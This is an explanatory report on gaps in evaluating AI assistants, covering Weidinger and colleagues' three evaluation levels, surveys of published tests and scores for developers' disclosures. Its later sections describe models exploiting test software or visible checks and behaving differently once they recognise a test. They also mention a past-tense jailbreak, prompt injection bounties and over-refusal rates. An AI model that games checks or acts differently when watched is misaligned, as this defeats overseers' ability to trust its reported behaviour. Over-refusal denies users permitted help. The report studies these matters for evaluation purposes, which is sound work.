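# Gaps in the evaluation of AI assistants, and how testing at three levels by several parties could close them

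## What evaluating an AI assistant involves

An AI assistant is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out actions for the user. Evaluating an assistant means measuring its capabilities, reliability or effects and judging the result against a goal or threshold. Most evaluators have examined only the model, the trained program at the assistant's core. But many of the risks arise only when people use the assistant, sometimes only after long use or when very many people use it at once.

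The case for testing more widely comes from two publications by researchers mostly at Google, which builds assistants itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, October 2023) proposed that evaluators work at three levels: the model, the people who use it, and the society around them. "Sociotechnical" refers to the view that people and machines together make a technology work. Chapter 19 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, April 2024) applied the proposal to assistants. Eight of the chapter's ten authors had also worked on the 2023 paper.

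### What makes an assistant hard to test

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, as software that pursues goals with some autonomy, takes instructions in natural language, and is meant to plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, in one or more fields, as the user would expect. They do not attribute beliefs or desires to it. Defining an assistant by its function helps evaluators because it lets them judge malfunctions against the user's expectations. For example, an assistant that sends an email its user did not want is malfunctioning, but it still counts as an assistant.

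Their example is a restaurant booking. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, presents options, and fills in the restaurant's form. A test with an answer key can cover some of these steps, but it is harder to score whether the whole task went well. Evaluators have to look outside the conversation to see whether the reservation exists, and the assistant may have made it in a way that would have surprised the user. The assistant has to meet expectations as well as follow instructions, so it can make a correct booking and still do something wrong along the way.

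An AI assistant takes whatever people type or say, so its range of inputs is practically unlimited, whereas the software that steers a self-driving car takes a restricted set. The assistant also replies with questions of its own, and each answer affects what the user writes next. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) states that effects on people vary with the user, the setting and the course of the conversation, and that models with similar capability scores can behave differently enough to leave users with different results.

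Assistants also adjust their behaviour to what they know about a user, so an evaluator who opens a fresh account does not see how the assistant behaves with long-standing users. Studying the accounts of real users would bring the test closer to real use, but Gabriel and colleagues warn that gathering more data on people's well-being can conflict with protecting their privacy.

Nobody knows in advance who will use a general-purpose assistant or for what, so evaluators have to guess. They can write out "critical user journeys", the steps a person might take to get something done, and begin with the risky ones, such as medical or legal questions. They also have to think of uses the designers never intended, such as an office worker growing emotionally attached to a scheduling tool or a criminal trying to get its help with a crime. These guesses can direct early tests, but evaluators still need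 to observe what people do with the assistant after release.

### The steps of an evaluation

In exploratory evaluation, people probe an assistant without a fixed plan to see what goes wrong. Directed evaluation, which can follow up on what they find, has four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, such as a risk or a performance goal, and then operationalises it, which means turning a broad concept into something observable. The evaluator then measures it and judges the result. Weidinger and colleagues argue that each step mixes technical decisions with decisions about what matters.

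An evaluator who chooses to test for bias, for example, has already put it ahead of other harms that the same budget could have covered. The evaluator then needs something observable to measure in place of bias. A common choice is the association between gender and occupation, such as whether a model writing a story about a nurse makes the nurse a woman. This measure leaves out age, religion, disability, nationality and social class. If human raters label the outputs, the results also depend on who the raters are. Finally, someone has to decide how strong an association is too strong. A model may fail when compared with an equal split of men and women but pass, with the same score, when compared with the actual make-up of the nursing profession.

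Early choices of this sort tend to stick. Researchers wrote two sets of test sentences, Winogender and Winobias, for the narrow problem of whether a language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general tests of bias, and the pairing of gender with occupation then seems to have carried over into tests of image generators.

The threshold can vary with the use even when the measurement is the same. A factual error rate that is too high for a news assistant may be tolerable in a creative writing tool. Weidinger and colleagues add that a threshold needs to come from a legitimate source, such as an expert group or a democratic institution.

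Evaluation results have two main uses. During development, engineers run the same tests at regular intervals and adjust the model to raise its scores, a practice they call hill-climbing. The results also support decisions about release and use. A developer may use them to decide whether to halt work until it fixes a problem. A company that wants to build on the model needs to know whether the model works equally well for all the company's customers, and regulators and users need to know whether anyone has tested the assistant for the purpose at hand.

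These uses conflict because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A test that engineers have spent months trying to improve a model's score on therefore gives weak assurance of safety. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to keep assurance tests separate from development tests, and not to share the assurance tests with the developer.

### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

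An assistant might be unsafe even if its model passed every test. The argument comes from safety engineering, especially the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, but can't establish safety from the valve alone, because safety depends on how the valve works with the rest of the plant. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a gun that fires just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but is safe to fire only in the desert.

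The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen even when no part fails. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals, which was normal for legs of that design. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, causing the lander to crash. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the software.

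The parts of a system can also be people and offices. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson writes that the ship's designers, the harbour's planners and the people who set the timetable each made sound decisions given the information they had, but didn't know how those decisions affected one another.

Testing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops between parts, and the parts fit together in a simple way. An assistant and its user form a feedback loop whenever they adapt to each other. The other two conditions may fail because of the software around a model, which in a commercial product can include input filters, output monitors, identity checks and content moderation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*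 (2025), which applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to AI, starts from the possibility that such processes interact in ways that analysing each one alone would not reveal.

Writers on AI draw different conclusions from Leveson's argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that a model cannot be safe in isolation, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler systems may be better for many safety-critical settings. Weidinger and colleagues take the milder position that tests of the model are critical but insufficient, which seems to be the better reading of Leveson. The argument implies that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but tests of the parts can still warn of problems. If a model gives wrong drug doses in a test, that is a reason for concern wherever someone plans to deploy it.

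The hard line has a point about general-purpose products. A chemical plant has boundaries and a known purpose, so engineers can describe the whole in which the valve has to be safe. No such description exists for an assistant that millions of people use as they please, so evaluators can only sample the contexts of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) favours Leveson's approach but cautions that any model of a system is partial, and that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to mistake a pass for proof of safety.

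### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues started from the idea that context is decisive and defined three levels of evaluation, each covering more of the context than the last. Their running example is misinformation, which evaluators can define and measure differently at each level.

Model-level evaluation, also called the capability layer, means testing the AI system or its parts without real users. An evaluator might count how often the assistant gives false answers to a fixed list of questions. This level also covers the training data and the filters around the model.

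Interaction-level evaluation, also called evaluation at the human interaction layer, measures how an assistant affects its users and, through them, other people. For misinformation, the evaluator would test whether users believe the assistant's false statements. That depends on who the users are, what they want from the assistant, and whether the product clearly labels generated content.

System-level evaluation, or the systemic impact layer, covers effects on society, the economy, institutions and the environment, including effects that appear only at scale. An evaluator might study whether misinformation spreads more widely, or whether people lose trust in the news, as more people rely on assistants. The answer depends partly on factors outside the software, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

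The word "system" means different things in "AI system" and "system-level". Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" for a model with its adaptations and filters, while *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses it only for a model within an application. "System-level" refers to the wider world in which people use the product.

Evaluators can work at any of the three levels at any time, even though the levels resemble stages in a product's life, from laboratory to user trial to mass use. Before a developer has trained anything, an economist can estimate likely effects from comparable technologies, and a psychologist can study why people believe false claims. Long after release, an engineer may go back to the training data. The order of the levels also does not reflect their importance.

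The boundaries between the levels are gradual. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, is normally a model-level method. But if the evaluator records how hard it is for a person to get the assistant to do something malicious, they are measuring an interaction. Similarly, an engineer can measure the energy a model uses per answer as an early indicator of environmental harm, but the actual harm depends on factors such as the local power grid and the water that nearby data centres draw for cooling.

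*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label training data, restates Weidinger and colleagues' scheme almost unchanged. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) also has three layers but sorts evidence by how widely it applies: abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle, knowledge of how it works in one setting, and systematic knowledge that connects behaviour, setting and outcomes across many sites. A study of one hospital would fall in the middle layer. In Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, it could fall at the interaction level or the system level, depending on whether the researchers measured effects on individual clinicians or on the provision of care.

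### Who does the evaluating

Developers, deployers and third parties all evaluate AI assistants. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, often the same organisation, builds it into a product or service. Third parties, such as auditors, public institutes, academic groups and civil-society bodies, do neither. Weidinger and colleagues broadly give developers the main responsibility for the model level, deployers for the interaction level and third parties for the system level, with each party keeping some responsibility for all three levels.

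Gabriel and colleagues illustrate the division with a school product. A cloud provider offers a model for answering questions in education, and should test both the model and the ways people are likely to use it. Another company adapts the model and sells it to students, so it is also responsible for checking that the finished assistant works and is safe in that setting. Neither company is well placed to learn how students across many schools and products use assistants for their assignments, or when their teachers consider that cheating. Someone outside both companies would have to go into the schools to find out.

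## Which risks go untested, and why

An evaluation gap is a known risk for which no valid evaluation exists, or for which one exists but nobody runs it where the risk arises. Some researchers have looked for these gaps by collecting the available tests and counting how many address each risk. Others have read what developers publish about their models and recorded what they leave out. Both approaches depend on public documents, so they cannot detect tests that a company ran but did not publish.

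### What tests existed by the end of 2023

Weidinger and colleagues collected, for their 2023 paper, every safety evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or the use of a method such as red-teaming. It counted only if someone had published results from applying it to a generative system.

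They sorted the evaluations by level, by type of output and by risk, using six broad areas of risk:

- Representation and toxicity harms, such as stereotypes and hateful content.
- Misinformation harms, where false or misleading content leads people to false beliefs.
- Information and safety harms, where a system leaks private data or reveals something hazardous.
- Malicious use, such as fraud or weapons development.
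- Human autonomy and integrity harms, for example when an assistant gains a person's trust and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harms, from exploitative data-labelling work to damage to the natural environment.

The collection had few or no evaluations for several of these areas, which Weidinger and colleagues call a coverage gap. Coverage was thinnest for information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even areas with more evaluations were not fully covered. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 17% of them measured bias by pairing gender with occupation, and several others considered only binary gender or skin colour.

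They also found a context gap, since most evaluations were done at the model level. There, evaluators mostly examined model outputs and paid less attention to training data.

The remaining gap concerned the type of output. Three quarters of all the evaluations tested text, four evaluations tested audio, and none tested video, although researchers could have tried existing tests for harmful video on generative systems. Weidinger and colleagues think this is partly because text systems spread first and attracted the most research. They do not think audio is safer. Speech recognition software works worse for some dialects than for others, and speech-generating software may well have the same fault, but they found no test for it. Evaluators can transcribe audio and run a text test on the transcript, but the transcript does not show whether the voice imitates a real person.

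Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the exercise with a more systematic search. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They also read the system cards of major models, in which developers report evaluations and safeguards at release. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023.

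The same three gaps appeared. There were still only four evaluations of audio and none of video. Of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% measured bias through gender and occupation, so the wider search had not found a much greater variety of bias tests. Malicious use had replaced information and safety among the areas with the thinnest coverage. These two categories overlap, since instructions for making a weapon are both hazardous information and an aid to malicious use, so the change may reflect how the team sorted borderline tests more than a difference in the tests themselves.

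Rauh and colleagues found few evaluations at the interaction or system level for any risk, though they were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for human autonomy. This makes sense because questioning a model can't show how it affects employment.

The second survey is a useful check on the first team's search but a weak check on its categories, because both teams worked at Google DeepMind, shared many members, and used the same three levels and six areas. The second search also covered only publications in English. The number of tests for a risk is a poor measure of how well it is covered, because ten versions of one narrow test still leave most of the risk unexamined. A count of zero is more informative, because it means evaluators have no ready-made test for that risk.

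Both surveys are also almost three years old. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024, since revised) that a small but growing number of studies now use simulated users or records of real conversations. One combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the people who had them. But most safety evaluations still score single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Those that involve people or longer conversations tend to be red-teaming exercises, which assume that the user means harm. Neither type of test covers a person who relies on an assistant for ordinary purposes over several months.

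### What developers publish

Even when a test exists, developers may not use it, or at least may not publish the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures this gap. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected the reports that developers had issued with 186 model releases, going back to 2018. They added 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. The paper calls a developer's reporting on its own model "first-party".

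The researchers looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each topic:

- 0 if the report contained no evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
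- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

A report could also earn a 1 for environmental and financial costs by giving technical details, such as the type of chip and the running time, that let a reader estimate them. Two annotators independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

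First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reports scored 2.64. For each topic, the table shows how many of the 186 release reports had nothing on it and how many third-party results the researchers found. A third-party source that tested several models counts as several results.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
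| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) included any information about data and moderation labour, and no third party had supplied what was missing. Outsiders with access to a model can test it for hate speech, but they cannot learn from it what its developer paid the people who labelled the data.

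In the paper, 0.77 is both the average for all first-party reports and the average at release for academic developers, who account for only eight of the 186 releases. At release, companies and non-profits each averaged 0.56 and government organisations 0.36. Weighting these figures by the number of releases gives an average of about 0.56 for all developers at release. The overall first-party average of 0.77 is higher, apparently because it includes results that developers published later, which tend to be more detailed. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it. Someone choosing a model at launch has only the release report, so 0.56 is the better guide to what they can learn.

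The comparison exaggerates how much more detail third parties report than developers. A developer that wrote nothing on a topic received a zero, whereas a third party that tested nothing does not appear in the data. The researchers also accepted third-party papers only if they had passed peer review, which favours detailed ones. Judging by the published figures, release reports averaged about 1.7 on the topics they addressed. That is still below the third parties' 2.64, but most of the gap comes from developers leaving topics out.

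First-party reports were also less detailed on six of the seven topics in a statistical model that controlled for the year, the country and the type of organisation. Developers' odds of a higher score were about nine times lower on financial costs and about a hundred times lower on unequal performance. The same caution about zeros applies to these figures. The seventh topic, labour, had no third-party results to compare.

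Reporting on the environment has fallen. Release reports averaged 2 or more on this topic in the second and third quarters of 2022, but below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The 2022 averages rest on only nine releases, and newer developers with poor reporting habits could have lowered the later ones. But the researchers also found declines across successive releases from the same developer. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

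The overall trend for bias is less steady. The average fell from about 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, based on 11 releases. It is too early to tell whether developers have started reporting more on bias again.

### What the scores leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* measures how fully developers describe their evaluations, not how good those evaluations are, so a poor test with a thorough write-up can earn a 3. The researchers argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until its developer has disclosed enough about it, so reporting is a sensible place to start.

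The seven topics also cover only effects that evaluators can study without knowing how people will use the model. The researchers left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which depend on use. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without testing anything at the interaction or system level.

The study also leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The researchers looked at reports that developers had produced with the UK's AI Security Institute and with the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. A low score therefore does not show that a company tests little. For example, the three xAI releases in the sample scored zero on all seven topics, but xAI may have tested them for dangers that the study did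 not count.

Large developers have a particular reason to test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' own rules for managing severe risks, rely on model evaluations to track misuse and catastrophic risks. Neither makes any decision depend on how the company treats its data labellers. Developers may still lack good tests for the risks they do track. Apollo Research (2024) warned that safety frameworks sometimes called for evaluations that did not yet exist or were too immature to provide robust evidence.

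### Where evaluators test each risk

The table below combines these findings for risks that matter to AI assistants, most of which Gabriel and colleagues discuss. "Routine" means that developers or third parties regularly use established tests. "Occasional" means that researchers have done some studies. "Rare or none" means at most a few isolated attempts. The ratings are approximate because the surveys use broader categories than the table does and stop in 2023 or 2025.

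| Risk | Model level | Interaction level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | Routine | Rare or none | Rare or none |
| Unequal performance or access | Routine | Rare or none | Occasional |
| False information | Routine | Occasional | Rare or none |
| Leaks of private information | Occasional | Rare or none | Rare or none |
| Help with weapons, fraud or hacking | Routine at large developers | Occasional | Rare or none |
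| Manipulation and emotional dependence | Occasional | Occasional | Rare or none |
| Harm to jobs and the economy | Rare or none | Occasional | Occasional |
| Environmental damage | Occasional | Rare or none | Occasional |
| Failures among many interacting assistants | Rare or none | Rare or none | Rare or none |

Every "routine" mark is in the model column. The occasional studies of people include experiments on whether readers can tell AI-generated text from human writing, research on users who grow attached to AI companions, and comparisons of programming with an AI system and programming with another person. At the system level, economists have forecast which jobs generative AI might affect and compared how quickly different countries adopt AI tools. Other researchers have estimated the carbon footprint of individual models.

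Some of the empty cells matter more than others. Environmental damage depends mainly on hardware, electricity and the volume of use, so a study of individual users would add little. The gap for emotional dependence is more serious, because the harm happens to the user and testing the model alone gives only indirect evidence of it. The problem in the last row may grow as more people use assistants. If many assistants book, buy and negotiate with one another for different users, they may fail to coordinate even though each follows its own user's instructions. Gabriel and colleagues call for new methods to study this.

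### Why the gaps persist

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* draws on interviews with ten people who develop, evaluate or govern AI models to explain why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, and the others for non-profits, universities or a civil-society organisation. The researchers found them through professional contacts, and eight were in North America. The researchers showed each person charts of the reporting trends before asking for an explanation, so the answers are informed opinions about why reporting has declined and do not independently confirm that it has.

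One cause is that many of the harms are hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues compare illegal content with manipulation. Checking a response against fixed criteria is enough to establish whether it contains illegal content, but finding manipulative language in a response doesn't show whether it changed the user's mind. That requires measuring the user, ideally in an experiment that shows what they would have decided otherwise. A count of manipulative phrases would lack construct validity as a measure of the harm, meaning that it would not measure what it is supposed to.

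The interviewees described similar difficulties. One said that bias depends so much on context that no real evaluations of it exist. That is too strong, given the hundreds of published results, but it fits the complaint that most of those tests are narrow. Another thought that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the evaluator has chosen a particular culture, which may help explain why developers and third parties cover that topic best.

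Environmental reporting has declined, even though developers had already shown that they could do it. The eight Meta releases in the sample averaged 2.75 out of 3 on this topic, while Anthropic's nine averaged zero. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, came out six to eighteen months after release. Measurement is difficult because the impact of a given amount of computing depends on where the data centre is, and some providers won't reveal the location. But this difficulty doesn't explain why developers that once published figures stopped.

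The interviewees said, more simply, that the figures could embarrass the company. One company employee said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said the political climate had made bias "something we downplay". Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. A university researcher observed that companies worry about toxic output because it is already part of how they manage corporate risk, but see less threat to their reputation from bias or unequal performance. A company protecting its reputation could therefore test thoroughly for hate speech and say nothing about its carbon emissions.

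Commercial priorities also affect which risks get tested. According to one company employee, evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Under that rule, a customer who asks about harmful output before buying gives the developer a reason to test for it. Data labellers and people who live near a data centre usually don't buy the product, so their concerns count for less unless a law requires the developer to address them.

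These accounts come from a handful of people, so they cannot show how common each motive is. A company could also have better reasons for publishing little. It might distrust its early results or lack the staff to prepare them for release, and one non-profit interviewee did mention a shortage of research staff. But the pattern of reporting fits concerns about reputation and business better than difficulty alone. Developers report most often on offensive content, which worries their customers, and now report less than they used to on environmental impact, even though they know how to report it.

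Evaluators also favour tests at the model level because they cost less. An automated benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, can be run on each new model with little extra work. A study of people needs participants, time and safeguards, and a study of long-term effects has to follow the participants for weeks or months. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a count in which only about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved data from human participants. Large numbers of users could be studied more cheaply through records of real conversations, but companies usually keep these private, and sharing them would raise privacy problems.

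Time pressure encourages developers to reuse familiar tests, as they did with Winogender and Winobias. Rauh and colleagues traced another example back to a 2019 test for bias in the sentiment of generated text, which OpenAI's GPT-3 paper used in modified form. The developers of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ran the same analysis with more prompts, and Google later drew on those prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxic language in several languages. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a risk that nobody tested in the early models can remain untested in their successors.

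Third parties do not have the developer's reputation to protect, but they have other limits. Rauh and colleagues suggest that evaluators focus on model outputs partly because anyone can query many commercial models through a public interface, while the training data and safety filters stay inside the company. Better access would help, but third parties would still mostly test popular models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones. The dataset behind *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* contains 242 third-party results for Google's models and one for EuroLLM, a language model from a European academic consortium.

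## Testing the model alone

Most tests that developers report at release are model-level evaluations, which involve no real users. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes tests of the model's safeguards, honesty, behavior when acting on its own, and dangerous capabilities. Evaluators build such tests mainly from benchmarks, human rating, grading by another model, red-teaming, and agent tasks in a simulated environment.

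### How the main methods work

The makers of a benchmark decide what to measure, write or collect the items, and define what counts as a correct answer. Evaluators then run a model on every item and report the share it gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school word problems that its makers intended as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key.

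Benchmarks work well when the right answer is known or a bad output is easy to recognise, so they are good at catching factual errors and plainly harmful replies. They can also catch excessive caution. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on another Anthropic model, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on a test of its responses to harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators need both figures, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests.

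Benchmarks also clearly show unequal performance across languages, because evaluators can keep the questions the same and change only the language. In a study of user satisfaction, people who speak different languages would also ask different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in 83 languages that found much weaker performance in languages with non-Latin scripts or little digital text. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

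Many outputs, such as a summary that might mislead or a reply to someone in distress, have no answer key, so evaluators can ask people to rate them. The raters follow written instructions and either score each output or choose the better of two. Several raters usually see the same outputs so that the evaluator can check how much they agree. People can notice faults that no scoring rule covers, such as a warning buried in a medical answer whose facts are all correct.

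Human rating is slow, and even experts disagree. In Bean and colleagues' review of published benchmarks, two experts assessed the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To save time, evaluators often use another model to grade outputs. They give the grader the prompt, the output and the marking instructions, then check a sample of its verdicts against human judgement. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* used a model to grade 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users. Grading them by hand at five minutes each would have taken one person about 4,000 hours, or two working years.

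The experts' majority verdict matched the grader's in 83.3% of the conversations they checked. The two verdicts would have matched about half the time by chance, so this is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A grader of that quality can help compare models over thousands of conversations, but its verdict on any single conversation is much less reliable.

Grading more responses does not help if the grader's errors all lean the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes evidence that model graders favour their own outputs. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the graders in that card come largely from the same model family as the model under test. Agreement between them might therefore reflect shared assumptions.

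Red-teaming finds harmful outputs that a fixed list of prompts would miss. The red team starts with a goal, such as getting instructions for a weapon, tries an approach, reads the reply and adapts the next attempt. Very simple tricks can work. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Developers can also invite outsiders to attack. Anthropic ran a one-week bug bounty for Claude Opus 4.8, rewarding people who reported weaknesses to prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the assistant will read, such as a web page.

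Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists with a single successful attack, but failing to find one proves little. The results depend on the team's members, number of attempts, tools and access. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers doubt whether these results are reproducible. Red-teaming is therefore better for finding faults to fix than for ranking models.

Agent tasks test what an assistant does as well as what it writes. Evaluators build an imitation of its workplace, such as a mock shopping website or an office with invented emails and files. They give the assistant a task, record every action, and inspect the result. For a restaurant booking, they could check whether the reservation appears in the imitation restaurant's records, and whether the assistant opened private emails that it didn't need.

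Such tasks can reveal dangerous capabilities more directly than written questions. A model might do well on a computer security exam and still fail to break into a practice network, or the reverse. Agent tasks also expose errors that stop a long job partway through. Bengio and colleagues mention that a pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task. Evaluators also set up "honeypots", scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, to see whether it does.

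The score on an agent task can mislead if the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a METR report describing cases in which leading models exploited the test's software or the visible checks on their code. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what the model did, at least for surprising successes.

### Why evaluators start with the model

Model-level tests are cheaper than studies of people, and they are repeatable. An engineer can run the same prompts before and after changing a model and attribute any difference in the results, beyond random variation, to that change. In a study of users, the people and their requests would have changed too.

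Evaluators can also run these tests on an unfinished model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of models available at several stages of training. They checked the larger model's outputs for signs that it recognised a test. The share of outputs with at least a weak sign was 0.9% after basic training, 3.4% after the model had learned from example answers, and 6.1% after training to reason at length. A developer who found an unwanted behaviour this way would know which stage to examine.

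Some tests are also too dangerous to run with the public. An evaluator in a closed laboratory can ask a model for help with a biological weapon and keep the answer there. If evaluators waited to see whether users got such help, they would discover the capability only after someone had misused it.

These advantages make the model level a sensible place to start, but the results need careful reading. Bengio and colleagues name three main limitations of current testing: many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and tests before release cannot reveal every way a model might fail.

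### Whether a test measures what it claims

A well-known example of poor construct validity is a stereotype benchmark item that associates "Norwegian" with "salmon". *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021), a critique of such benchmarks, takes its title from this item. Norway exports a lot of salmon, and it is hard to see whom the association harms. If a benchmark counts it alongside links between a nationality and crime, the total score mixes prejudice with general knowledge. A developer could then improve the score by weakening the model's association between Norway and salmon.

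Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses across the field. From about 46,000 papers at leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and 29 experts reviewed them. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

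The choice of questions can also distort a result. If a mathematics benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so the score won't predict how well a model handles larger ones. Format requirements can cause a different error, because a model may lose marks for setting out a correct answer wrongly. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structure. Evaluators can test formatting separately to see how much it affects the score.

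Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Omitting them is a problem of precision more than validity, but it can lead to equally unsupported claims. Suppose one model gets 85% of 500 questions right and another gets 87%. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 percentage points. The two-point lead could easily be due to chance, and a company that switched models because of it might gain nothing.

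The review covers only text and image benchmarks from research conferences up to 2024. It does not show how good AI companies' private tests are. But many public benchmarks appear in system cards, and outsiders cannot check whether the private tests have the same faults.

### When good scores do not carry over to real use

A valid test can lose its value if the model's training data included the questions, a problem called contamination. The model may then repeat answers from memory, and the evaluator will mistake recall for ability. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose this overlap. Reusing old questions adds to the risk because they are more likely to have entered the training data. According to Bean and colleagues, 38% of the benchmarks drew on earlier benchmarks or human exams.

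Evaluators can limit contamination by writing new questions from recent material, as the LiveBench benchmark does, or by keeping the questions secret. But new questions make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, and outsiders can't spot a bad item, like the one about salmon, when the questions are secret.

Benchmarks also stop being informative when the best models all score about the same. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separated the leading models well. A saturated test can still detect when a model has become worse, but it gives little information about which of two good models is better.

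Even a fresh and difficult test may differ too much from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong scores had given unsafe or ambiguous responses.

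Better test design can partly close this gap without involving users. *ImpactBench* cites an experiment in which researchers gave 15 models the same instructions all at once or spread over several turns. Performance fell by about 39% on average when the instructions were spread out, mainly because the models became less reliable. Most benchmarks would miss this drop because they score single replies, but an evaluator can reproduce it by splitting up the prompts.

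### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to design around. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the evaluator will overestimate its safety. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could also behave worse, because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either way, the result no longer reflects how the model will behave with users.

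*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. The figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that training can make a model much more likely to recognise a test.

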